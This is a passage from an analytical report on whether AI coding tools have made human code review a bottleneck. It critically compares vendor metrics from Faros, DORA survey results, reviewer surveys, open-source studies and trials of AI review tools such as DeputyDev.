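| Average size of a pull request | +154% | +51.3% |
| Time in review | +91% | +199.6% (average), +441.5% (median) |
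| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

### What "low to high adoption" compares

Faros measures adoption by how many of a team's developers use AI tools. For each team, it takes the two quarters with the lowest adoption and the two with the highest, and calculates how much each metric changed between them. For example, if a team merged 10 pull requests per developer each month when a fifth of its developers used AI, and 15 when four-fifths did, the change would be 50%. This method compares each team with itself at another time, although Faros often writes of "teams with high AI adoption", which sounds like a comparison between different teams.

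AI use grew over the two years of data, so the low-adoption quarters are usually the earlier ones. Other changes during that time, such as layoffs or a new approval rule, therefore also affect the result. Unlike He and colleagues or Chen and Stratton, Faros has no comparison group to correct for this.

The weekly usage figures may also depend on how busy a team is. During a quarter with long holidays, fewer developers open an AI tool and fewer merge anything, which can look like evidence that low adoption causes low output.

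Faros also calculates rank correlations. It sorts the observations once by AI use and once by the metric, then checks how well the two orders match. This shows how consistently two things move together, but not why or by how much. Faros reports only metrics with a statistically significant correlation and data from at least six companies. This removes some noise, but it also leaves out metrics that stayed flat and favours estimates that came out too large by chance. The FAQ says the research used "causal analysis", but the download page for *The Acceleration Whiplash* more accurately calls the findings correlations.

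Faros found no significant correlation in 2025 between AI adoption and delivery speed or quality at the company level. This is limited evidence against such an effect, because a test across companies has far fewer observations than one across 1,255 teams. Most of the companies had also reached widespread use only in the last two or three quarters, and most developers were still using only autocomplete.

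### Percentages without starting points

An increase of 441.5% means that the median time in review became 5.4 times as long. Faros doesn't give the starting time. A median of half an hour would have risen to just under three hours, which few teams would consider a serious problem, but a median of two days would have risen to almost eleven days. Teams differ widely in speed. In LinearB's *2025 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2025), which covers 3,026 organizations, total cycle time is under 26 hours in the best group and over 167 hours in the worst.

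The average time in review tripled, a smaller increase than the median's. That would make sense if most reviews used to be quick and a few very slow, because the very slow ones have a large influence on the average. For example, a median of two hours and an average of 20 hours would become about 11 and 60 hours.

It is also unclear when a review is counted as starting and ending. Faros says the review times in the 2026 report come from work management systems such as Jira, where a task can count as "in review" because someone moved it to that column, and may stay there until someone remembers to move it again. The same uncertainty applies to the median wait for a first review, which rose by 156.6%.

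Pull requests that merge without any review rose by 31.3%, a figure also widely misread as the share of pull requests that now merge that way. LinearB puts that share below 0.7% at the best organizations and above 13% at the weakest. A 31.3% rise would take 0.7% to 0.9% and 13% to 17%.

Even that assumes Faros means the share of pull requests merged without review. If it means the number, part of the rise reflects more merging. With 16.2% more merges per developer and no change in the number of developers, the share would have grown by only about 13%. The figure also leaves out pull requests that only an AI reviewed. AI agents reviewed a quarter of the pull requests in the 2026 data, up from none in the earlier dataset, so human review may have declined more than the figure suggests.

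The 2026 report doesn't give the time from opening a pull request to merging it. Its "PR merge rate" is the number of pull requests merged per developer, not how fast they merge or what share is accepted. The nearest measure is lead time from commit to production, which rose by 480.4%. That measure includes testing and deployment and covers only about a tenth of the dataset, and Faros advises caution with it.

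Readers can't safely combine the percentages either. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.579/3.427 = 0.46), yet merges per developer rose. Probably either the two measures cover different teams, or a few teams that started with hardly any incidents inflate the per-pull-request figure. The bug figures are more consistent, since rises of 54% per developer and 28.7% per pull request imply about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the reported 16.2%.

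The numbers change further as people repeat them. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%", but 9% and 54% are separate increases from two datasets. He also writes that the wait for a first review and the average review time roughly doubled, but the wait grew to 2.6 times its earlier length and the review time tripled.

### From 98% more merges to 16%

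Faros warns that its two reports cover different sets of companies and do not show a precise year-to-year trend. However, its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* puts both sets of figures in one table and describes the move from 91% to 441% as a deepening bottleneck. The table labels both figures as medians, but the summary of the 2025 findings says only "review time". If the 91% was an average, the comparable 2026 figure is 199.6%.

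Merges rose 16.2% in Faros's later report, compared with 98% in the earlier one. Faros thinks the most likely reason for the smaller rise is that poor code slowed review. That could be true, but the number of pull requests opened would be better evidence. If teams opened 60% more and merged 16% more, something between the two steps held them back, but if they opened only 16% more, review would not explain the small increase. The later report's baseline may also be less useful, because its two years of data begin in 2024, when many developers already had AI tools.

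The 2025 figures do not fit the bottleneck explanation well. Faros called human approval a critical bottleneck, yet merges per developer nearly doubled. Reviewers may have been slower or less careful, but they did not stop the extra code from merging.

Faros found that completed epics per developer rose by 66.2%, more than merges did. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that review was capping finished software in 2026, since a cap would be expected to make completed projects grow more slowly than merges. But the task records raise doubts. Tasks linked to a pull request rose by 210% per team, far more than merges per developer. Teams may have grown, or several tasks may share one pull request. Teams may also have started linking their work more consistently. This practice varies widely between organizations, and LinearB's benchmarks for the share of branches linked to an issue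 run from under 51% to over 81%. If record-keeping changed that much, managers may also have started to define epics differently. Among the tenth of the dataset that tracks deployments, weekly deployments fell by 11.7%.

Faros has a commercial interest in how readers understand these results. Visitors who fill in the form for the 2025 report on the page *AI Coding Tools Took Off. Engineering Performance Didn't* agree to receive promotional messages. The 2026 report recommends enforceable review rules and better context for AI agents, and Faros sells a policy engine and a live model of a company's engineering activity. Its interpretation of similar findings has also changed. *Lab vs. Reality* presented a 47% rise in the pull requests developers handled each day as a benefit of working in parallel, but in 2026 Faros described a 67.4% rise as "thrashing".

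Faros' counts may be accurate, but they cover only its own customers, and Faros acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that results may differ elsewhere. These customers pay to measure their engineering work, perhaps because they already suspected a problem.

### What DORA found

Writers often wrongly credit the Faros figures to DORA, a research group within Google Cloud. Moore (2026), for example, attributes the 98%, 91% and 154% to DORA's 2025 report and rates a claim that includes the 98% figure as "almost certain". The mistake is easy to make because Faros's article about DORA's findings lists Faros's own numbers under a heading about DORA's advice.

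DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on interviews and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Among people with similar traits, working environments and processes, those with higher AI adoption reported faster but less stable software delivery. Speed covers how long a change takes to reach production, how often the team deploys and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. Stability covers how many deployments need urgent repair and how many are unplanned fixes. Moore's summary that delivery stayed flat is therefore wrong about DORA too.

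In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. The next year, AI adoption went with higher throughput, and DORA's researchers suggest this is because tools improved and teams learned to use them. TechTarget (2025) quotes Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, as saying it was no surprise that throughput improved before stability did. The survey can't show whether stability will improve too.

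DORA's definition of adoption complicates the comparison because it combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem to solve, and how much they trust its output. Someone whose AI tools work well will probably trust them more, so a high score reflects success with AI as well as use of it. This may explain some of the association with faster delivery. The results also provide little evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode.

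DORA offers advice about code review but doesn't measure it. It describes a hypothetical team that maps its work, finds that code review is the bottleneck, and decides to use AI to improve review instead of generating more code.

Faros argues that its data contradict DORA's, because companies with strong engineering practices had the same quality problems as others, but the two reports measure different outcomes. DORA found that AI was more positively associated with organizational performance, such as profitability and customer satisfaction, where internal development platforms were good. A company could improve on those measures and still have more incidents. Both reports also have commercial ties. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools, and DORA's *Sponsors* lists Swarmia, which sells engineering analytics.

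### What companies report about their own teams

Mergify, which sells software for merging pull requests, has published counts for its own engineers. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, excludes bots and gives these averages for each engineer per working day:

| Year | Pull requests per engineer per day | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | – |
| 2024 | 1.5 | +15% |
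| 2025 | 1.7 | +13% |
| 2026 (projected from part of the year) | 2.7 | +59% |

The team's output has roughly doubled in three years. Danjou credits better AI models for the latest jump, but there was no comparison group, and staff changes or a new kind of project could also raise a single team's average.

Danjou argues that developers can now produce five or six pull requests a day while reviewers handle no more than before. That output is about twice what his own team achieves, and he gives no review times or counts of open pull requests. His personal record suggests that reviewers kept up, since he merged about 330 pull requests in 2025 and is on course for about 650 in 2026. He writes that each one still needs a human review. The reviewers may have kept up by reading less carefully. Danjou says that running several AI sessions at once has made his own judgment shallower.

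He writes that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are allowed to approve changes to certain parts of the code, and that AI adds to their reviewing work. He recommends merging routine dependency updates automatically and saving careful review for changes that are hard to undo. Mergify is developing tools that sort pull requests this way, so the advice also supports its business.

Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, reports in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She spent days on a feature whose pull request was too large for any one reviewer to grasp. When the team split it up, one part depended on a second, the second depended on a third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, colleagues changed the same files, and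 by the end of the week the main branch was broken.

More reviewing hours would have solved only part of that problem, because the team also had to deal with merge conflicts and with parts that could not be merged separately. One of its remedies was conditional approval, which lets a reviewer approve a change on the condition that its tests later pass. This avoids waits of up to 12 hours between time zones but doesn't reduce reading time. Boonstra gives no measurements, so it is impossible to tell how much each remedy helped.

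Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. She said verification, code review and security had become the obstacles, and warned that the volume of code could also strain automated build and test systems. Her team sells the tool that speeds up writing code, so it has reason to say that writing is no longer the problem. But it also has unusually good access to AI, which makes it harder to blame the remaining delays on poor tools or inexperience with them.

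Some of the extra review may go to work that nobody needed urgently. O'Reilly cites an Anthropic study in which 27% of AI-assisted work would not have happened without AI. That 27% might include useful internal tools, but it might also include minor improvements that take a senior engineer an afternoon to review. A company could reduce its reviewers' workload by not starting those minor improvements.

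Test systems may already be limiting output at other companies. O'Reilly also cites data from CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code automatically. Across 28 million runs, overall activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main branch fell by 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Some changes therefore stall before a reviewer would normally approve them. A manager who saw only the growing number of open pull requests could mistake this for a shortage of reviewers.

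### Where independent studies agree

Independent studies support the vendors' claim that AI raises the number of pull requests, although usually by less than 98%. The higher of Chen and Stratton's two estimates for agents is only 35.7%.

Independent evidence also indicates that pull requests are getting larger, though they grew far more at the company He and colleagues studied than in Chen and Stratton's panel. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that in its 391 Java repositories, the median pull request with signs of agent use changed 93 lines, compared with 52 for those without.

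Review times also rose in Chen and Stratton's panel, but by roughly half, far less than the factor of 5.4 that Faros reports. In the Java repositories, agent-supported pull requests merged faster than the others, after a median of 0.6 hours compared with 9.7 hours. But the median repository had only three people who opened pull requests, which probably means that many authors across these repositories had nobody to wait for. AI does not slow merging everywhere, and the delays that Faros describes are more likely where a change needs a colleague's approval.

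The claim that quality has declined has the least support from independent research. Bug reports in Chen and Stratton's study and revert rates in He and colleagues' study show no such decline. Neither study covered production incidents, so neither can confirm or refute the increase in outages and other serious failures that Faros reports.

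## What reviewers say about their workload

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about their work in 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 responses. Reviewers can say whether a review was slow because they were reading, waiting for an answer or too tired to start, which timestamps can't show. The participants all work for one large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available.

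### Who answered

The interviewees were mostly senior developers chosen for their heavy review load. Some get through changes very quickly. One engineer reported reviewing about 100 pull requests a week in six to ten hours, or four to six minutes each. Of the 23 who gave a figure, only six spend more than ten hours a week on review.

The researchers invited a random sample of developers to take the survey. About 9% responded, which implies nearly 29,000 invitations. The respondents may not be typical, because people chose whether to reply. Overwhelmed reviewers may have been keen to say so, or may have had no time for a questionnaire. In the survey's central comparison, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder. The true share would be about 5% if none of the nonrespondents felt that way, and about 96% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the usual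 margin of error (about three percentage points here) doesn't cover this uncertainty.

Each respondent saw a random selection of question blocks, so people who were tired of reviewing couldn't pick out the questions about tiredness. As a result, far fewer than 2,590 people answered each workload question. Most of the comparisons with the time before AI drew about 300 answers each.

### Which problems grew and which did not

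Of the 911 people who rated the previous six weeks, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had been difficult, and 18% disagreed. Of the 825 who compared the present with the time before authors used AI to write code, 56% found keeping up harder now and 22% found it easier.

The table shows what reviewers said about specific problems. The first two columns leave out people who saw no change.

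| Problem | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI | Now happens at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than she wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| Poor explanations cost the reviewer extra time | 42% | 25% | 34% |
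| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| The code broke the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| The author's response did not address the comments | 24% | 31% | 14% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

Missing test evidence is one of the most common complaints, but as many reviewers see it less often as see it more often. Asking only about current problems would probably have made AI look like the cause. The same is true of code that breaks conventions. Nearly half of the respondents said pull request descriptions had improved. Interviewees suggested that this is because AI has increased the number of pull requests with a proper description, but they complained that these descriptions often leave out why the author made the change.

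The answers show how many people noticed an increase, but not how large it was. A reviewer who went from one oversized change a month to two would answer "more often", and so would one who went from one to ten. People are also comparing the present with their memory of a time that may be years ago.

Reviewers' reports that it is "harder to keep up" also don't show whether review limits output. Suppose two reviewers each used to receive 20 pull requests a week and now receive 30. One stays late and reads all 30, while the other reads 20 and leaves ten waiting. Both would truthfully say that keeping up has become harder, but only the first reviewer's team merges more code. Self-reports are good evidence of how reviewing feels and why people cut it short, but researchers need counts to find out how much reviewers can handle or how much software their team finishes.

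The finding on thoroughness is the closest to something other researchers have measured. Nearly half of the respondents say they review less carefully than they would like more often than before, which fits the growth in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues followed. Many respondents believe they are missing things, which makes it less convincing that silent approvals grew because there was less to find, although the respondents work at a different company.

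### Why a change takes more effort to review

When authors submit AI-written code that they have barely looked at, reviewers end up doing work that authors used to do. Before AI, authors usually had to understand a change in order to write it. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and being told that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. Another tried to coach an author's agent through several rounds of comments, with the author only relaying messages, and the agent still didn't get it right.

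Reviewers have also lost the time they used to save by reading more lightly when they knew a colleague's code generally worked. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Reviewing could therefore take longer even if the average change were no worse than before, because reviewers can no longer tell which changes are safe to skim.

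Interviewees often found it hard to tell what an author intended. AI tools tend to add code for situations nobody asked about, and a reviewer can't see whether the author wanted it. One interviewee often asks, and the author often says no. The survey gives this complaint less support. Changes that seem unimportant or unnecessary may have become more common (38% of respondents see them more often and 25% less often), but the evidence is weak. There was no clear change in how often reviewers lacked the author's reasoning.

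Some mistakes can pass every existing test, and only someone who knows how people use the product can catch them. In one case, an AI-written fix solved the reported problem but would have changed how nearly all users view their mail, and the team noticed only after merging the code.

All 24 interviewees mentioned volume, and many connected it with pressure from management. One said that leaders assume AI can do a task in 40 minutes and leave reviewing out of the estimate. Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week. Some of the pressure therefore comes from what managers count, which may also have been true at the company with the doubling target.

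The interviews were more negative than the survey on several points. Interviewees said that authors repeat the same mistakes, ignore comments and show less respect for reviewers' time. Survey respondents reported all three less often than before AI. Newman and her colleagues think this may be because the interviewees review more than most, and some work on old code that AI handles badly. If so, averages across all developers understate the burden on the people whose approval matters most, and a company could have a serious shortage of reviewers even if its typical developer was coping well.

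### Fatigue, mentoring and knowledge of the code

Of the 322 people who answered questions about code review, 56% agreed that it drains them more than it used to, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% said they have less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. The evidence that reviewing increasingly gets in the way of their other work is weaker (32% said it happens more often and 21% less often). Reviewing may have become more tiring per hour as well as taking more hours. One interviewee who tried to keep full control of AI-written code said he eventually lost the patience to read it line by line.

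The clearest loss is in mentoring. Respondents agreed, by 62% to 19%, that their exchanges with authors feel less like chances to mentor someone. When a reviewer explains a mistake to a junior engineer, the engineer may avoid it in later changes. If she pastes the comment into an agent, the agent fixes the current change, but she may learn nothing. The agent may also repeat the mistake unless somebody adds the lesson to its standing instructions. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later.

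Half of the respondents to another question also agreed that review has become less useful for learning low-level programming techniques, and 28% disagreed. This loss may matter less if developers need those techniques less.

Reviewers disagree about whether they are losing track of their own codebase. When Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for maintaining that understanding, 43% said yes and 38% said no, a gap too small to show which view is more common. Some interviewees worry about it a great deal. One said he hasn't let his review agent run unattended because reviewing is his main way of knowing what is happening in the product. Self-reports are unreliable here because people don't always notice what they no longer understand. A better test would be to ask engineers what a change will break and compare their predictions with those from earlier years.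 The survey also provides little evidence about people who started reviewing after AI arrived, because they made up only 8% of respondents.

### AI review and the difficulty of keeping up

In the survey, 82% of the reviewers had used AI for review themselves, and four-fifths of those used it at least half the time. A larger share, 93%, had seen a review bot comment on a pull request. Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, versus 4% who said it had made it worse), and most felt faster (68%, versus 11% who felt slower).

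Newman and colleagues then checked whether people who used AI review, or saw more of it, had less trouble keeping up. None of their four measures of use and exposure was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16).

Reviewers who say that AI makes them faster may still spend more time reviewing. If each review takes 20% less time but 40% more pull requests arrive, total reviewing time grows by 12%. Reviewers may also misjudge their own speed, which trials of review tools can measure more directly.

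The correlation can't show whether AI review helps, because the people with the most to review have the strongest reason to use it. Suppose one reviewer gets ten pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each without AI. Her colleague gets 30 a week and uses AI to cut the time per review to 20 minutes. He spends ten hours a week on reviews and she spends five, so he reports more difficulty. But without AI he would need 15 hours. A survey would link AI use with a heavier burden even though AI saved him five hours. One interviewee said the workload came first, and that they wrote a review agent because reviews threatened to take up whole working days.

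AI review could also add to the burden. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found that open-source maintainers faced more pull requests and more reviewing work after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. The survey correlation could arise because AI brings more work, because overworked people turn to AI, or both.

Nearly everyone at this company has come across AI review and most people use it, yet 62% still find it difficult to keep up. Whatever causes the difficulty, the tools haven't saved enough time to remove it for most people.

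The respondents' complaints about the tools may explain why. More than half said AI comments miss important issues at least half the time, and about as many found the comments too wordy or complex that often. Reviewers have to read the AI's comments as well as the code, and 89% of those who answered a question about such comments said they check whether the comments are valid. The most common use of AI was to understand a change (79%), and 23% let it post unedited comments. After relying on AI, 46% worry at least half the time that they haven't looked closely enough themselves.

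### What reviewers think would help

Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies people had used or seen, and which two they found most helpful. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, divides the second figure by the first.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
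| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Require a change to be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Offer review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

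Self-review by authors ranks first, partly because many people have seen it. Few have seen review training, but most of those who have seem to rate it highly. The last column assumes that people chose only from remedies they knew. It overstates support for the rarer ones, because someone who had seen only two remedies would have put both in the top two.

Assigning more people or hours does surprisingly poorly, given how many respondents say they can't keep up. Perhaps the additional people don't know the code. Many reviewers may also resent spending time on problems the author should have fixed, and more hours wouldn't change that.

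The researchers compared AI-related remedies using a Plackett–Luce model, which estimates from people's choices how likely each option is to come first. Having authors run an AI review before they ask a human scored 0.29. Using several AI passes or several agents scored 0.20, and giving the AI instructions specific to the team or repository scored 0.11. If people had no preference among the 14 options, each would score about 0.07, so the first two are clearly popular.

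The same model is much less informative about how reviewers should divide their attention. Concentrating on certain parts of a change and setting aside more time for review tie for first at 0.16 each. With eight options, a score of 0.125 would mean no preference, and that value is within the margin of error for all eight, so the ranking gives managers little reason to prefer one over another.

These scores all measure opinions about helpfulness. To learn whether self-review shortens the queue, a company could require it in half of its teams and compare review times, comments and later faults. It might find that authors spend 20 minutes to save a reviewer 10. That could still be worthwhile if the reviewer is one of only two people who know the payment code, because her time is scarcer than the author's.

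### The view from open source

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, many of whom work on public projects. The researchers emailed 516 reviewers in repositories where coding agents had opened pull requests and 3,357 other open-source developers, and also advertised on LinkedIn. At most about 6% of those emailed gave a usable answer. The sample does have relevant experience, since 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written.

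Of the reviewers surveyed, 78% said that they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem and another 35% called them a minor one, so most of these reviewers consider them at most a minor problem. The question described the submissions as low-effort, which may have encouraged complaints.

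Only 13% of reviewers in this survey would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output, while 56% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understand it. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, selected by 65%, was a vague or generic AI-written description. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, however, descriptions had improved. Colleagues probably share a task and can ask each other questions, so even a bland summary helps. A maintainer who receives code from a stranger may have little besides the description to go on.

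*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked people whether they would accept various changes by humans and by AI without further explanation if all tests passed. For a refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, 52% would probably accept a human's version and only 20% an AI's. For low-risk cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. The gap makes sense for refactoring, because tests may not reveal that some behaviour has changed. But the AI question always came second and put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation, so the true gap is probably smaller.

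Many respondents teach less when they see little human effort behind a change. Of the 195 who gave a usable answer about how they communicate, 28% described their reviews of AI-written code as more direct and less educational. One compared an AI-written pull request to a document to audit. Several said they give detailed feedback when an author has clearly worked hard, but stop when they suspect someone has only typed a prompt. This could discourage serious beginners who use AI, because reviewers may not be able to tell them from people who don't care.

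For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) read a volunteer mentors' mailing list, along with blogs and Reddit threads, and found the same loss among the mentors. Mentors used to be able to tell from a newcomer's mistakes what the newcomer had found confusing. AI hides those clues, and one mentor felt that reviewing had become unpaid work for robots. Another wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. When experienced volunteers withdraw and newcomers learn less, a project has fewer future reviewers, so the shortage can continue even after submissions fall.

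Afroz and colleagues checked these complaints against the records of 294 widely used projects. They compared what happened in 2025 with an estimate of what would have happened if nothing had changed. The number of pull requests rose, and the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the estimate. This supports the maintainers' accounts, but the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025. The lower merge rate could mean that submissions were worse or that maintainers had less time for them.

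Public complaints can show what bothers people, but not how many are bothered. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts found by searching Reddit and Hacker News for the phrase "AI slop". Someone who is happy with AI-written pull requests has no reason to use those words, and the researchers dropped the one thread that was mainly about using AI successfully. One team described in the posts has six reviewers and receives 30 pull requests a day, or five each. Others have set rules, such as refusing to review anything over 500 lines.

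*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reports that maintainers complain in their projects' policies that large AI-written changes often add features nobody requested. They must then decide during the review whether each feature should exist at all. A tool that checks the code for errors doesn't make that decision, so quicker checking might not be enough.

### A causal map of the complaints

If overload makes reviewers worse at reviewing, their capacity will shrink just when they need more of it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* examines how that might happen. Its researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models tagged passages in the sample, and the researchers used the tags to build a causal map by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. For three of the links, the direction of the effect depends on circumstances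 or practitioners disagree about it.

On the map, a heavier review load leads reviewers to read less closely. It also lowers their motivation, partly because it leaves them less time to write code, which many prefer to reviewing. Polished AI-written code makes skimming more tempting because it looks as if someone competent wrote it. Reviewers who skim get through more changes in the short term, but they catch fewer faults and learn less about the code.

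The researchers call this growing lack of understanding "comprehension debt." It makes the next review of the same code harder, so the reviewer either takes longer or skims again. Her skills may also fade if she rarely writes code herself. In the earlier queueing example, ten reviewers could always handle 50 pull requests a day. If the map is right, a few months of overload could reduce that number, at least for careful reviews, and it wouldn't recover as soon as the queue emptied.

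The map also includes links that have the opposite effect. A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code reads it more closely, which takes longer but catches more problems. A team can require human review only for risky changes, which leaves more time for them. AI can handle routine problems so that people can concentrate on the design, but they may then lose touch with the details even if they pay close attention.

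The researchers present this as a theory for others to test. Early enthusiasts and companies that sell review tools wrote some of the articles and posts, and some of the texts may be AI-written. Many people repeat that tired reviewers approve anything, but the repetition is not independent evidence. The survey by Newman and colleagues agrees with some of the map, since many respondents feel drained and review less thoroughly than they want to. It found no clear answer on the loss of understanding, which the loop depends on.

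Data from public repositories are also mixed. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents in the researchers' own sample had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human pull requests, which suggests that reviewers have not simply given up. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also cites Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approve more of agents' changes over time and comment on fewer. These findings could both be true if people now review more changes but spend less time on each.

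## Whether automated review adds capacity

At the company that He and colleagues followed, careful human review stayed slower than before even though automated tools came to cover about 84% of pull requests. Newman and colleagues likewise found that reviewers who used AI had no less trouble keeping up. A tool that comments on every change immediately raises review coverage, but it adds reviewing capacity only if people get through more changes in the same hours and still catch the problems that matter.

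A team can use an automated review tool to help a human reviewer, to clean up or sort changes before a human sees them, or to approve changes that no human will read.

### How an AI reviewer handles a pull request

*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at the healthcare company TATA 1mg. When an author opens a pull request, the code-hosting service notifies DeputyDev, which makes a temporary copy of the repository. It divides the code into meaningful pieces, such as functions, and searches for the ones related to the changed lines. If a change alters a function that processes orders, for example, the search should find the other code that relies on it. The tool also collects the author's description, the Jira task and any linked design page.

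DeputyDev then sends this material to a language model with six sets of instructions, which cover security, documentation, performance, maintainability, errors and business requirements. The model checks each of its answers once. DeputyDev then removes comments with low confidence scores, merges comments about the same line, and shows the remaining comments beside the code, often with a suggested replacement. In one case, a programmer had set the minimum length of a list of recently viewed products to four, and the tool commented that the Jira task specified two.

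Automated review comments usually arrive before a colleague has opened the change. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found median waits of one to five minutes. The author can fix the code, reply or ignore the comment, and the human reviewer sees what happened. The organization's rules determine whether the tool can also approve a change. Meta allows it for some low-risk changes.

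### How much time a tool has to save

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes per change and has six hours a week for reviewing, so she can review 12 changes. An AI reviewer saves her ten minutes on each, but she spends five minutes checking its comments. Each change now takes 25 minutes, so she can review 14.4 a week, or 20% more. If coding agents double the number of changes submitted from 12 to 24 a week, she can review only 60% of them, and the backlog grows by almost ten changes every week.

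| Minutes saved per change | Minutes spent checking comments | Total minutes per change | Changes reviewed per week | Share of 24 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 14.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 50% |
| 10 | 15 | 35 | 10.3 | 43% |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 24 | 100% |

If pull requests double and a reviewer's hours were already full, the tool would have to halve her time per change for her to keep up. A 20% gain would be enough if she had previously needed less than 60% of her reviewing hours. A tool that leaves many comments can easily make things worse, because every minute she spends checking them cancels a minute saved.

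The calculation assumes that she still catches the same problems. If she used to find serious bugs in the ten minutes she no longer spends, she is accepting more changes by reviewing them less well.

### Trials with human reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured both review time and faults found. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers worked without AI in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

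| | Without AI | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Planted faults reported (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

None of the differences in time is statistically significant. There is no sign of a saving, though with 24 reviews per group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from those reviews found few others.

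GPT-4 is now an old model, but the complete list stands in for a perfect tool, so the results from developers who had the list don't depend on how good AI was in 2024. They took about a third longer than developers without AI and reported twice as many of the faults. A better tool might therefore help reviewers catch more problems per hour without helping them review more changes. It might also save them time once they learned to trust it, since these participants were new to the tool and checked its comments against the code.

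Khare and colleagues got a more favourable result from a trial of DeputyDev in the summer of 2024. For 30 days, an early version of the tool reviewed a third of the pull requests, while the others formed two control groups. The researchers excluded the largest quarter and the smallest tenth of the changes, leaving 721. The median review took 0.41 hours with the tool, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 hours in the control groups.

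Comparing the two control groups shows how much the results vary by chance. For changes of 201 to 500 lines, review took 0.58 hours per line in one control group and 1.27 in the other, although neither had DeputyDev. The results were more consistent for changes of up to 50 lines, where review time per line was more than 40% lower with the tool than in either control group. DeputyDev therefore probably sped up reviews of small changes, but the trial provides little evidence about its effect on large ones.

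The measured review time also gives little indication of how long reviewers worked, because the average review lasted between 198 and 278 hours and must have included long waits. If reviewers picked the pull requests with AI comments first, those would finish sooner and the others later, even if nobody spent less time reviewing. Khare and colleagues built the tool, and their company sells it. They did not compare how many faults got through review.

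By contrast, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports a slowdown at another company, Beko, where the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes with an AI reviewer, although the trend differed between projects. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI reviewer's comments as resolved. Some of the delay may have been worthwhile, since fixing real problems takes time, but most of the developers who answered a survey saw only a minor improvement in quality.

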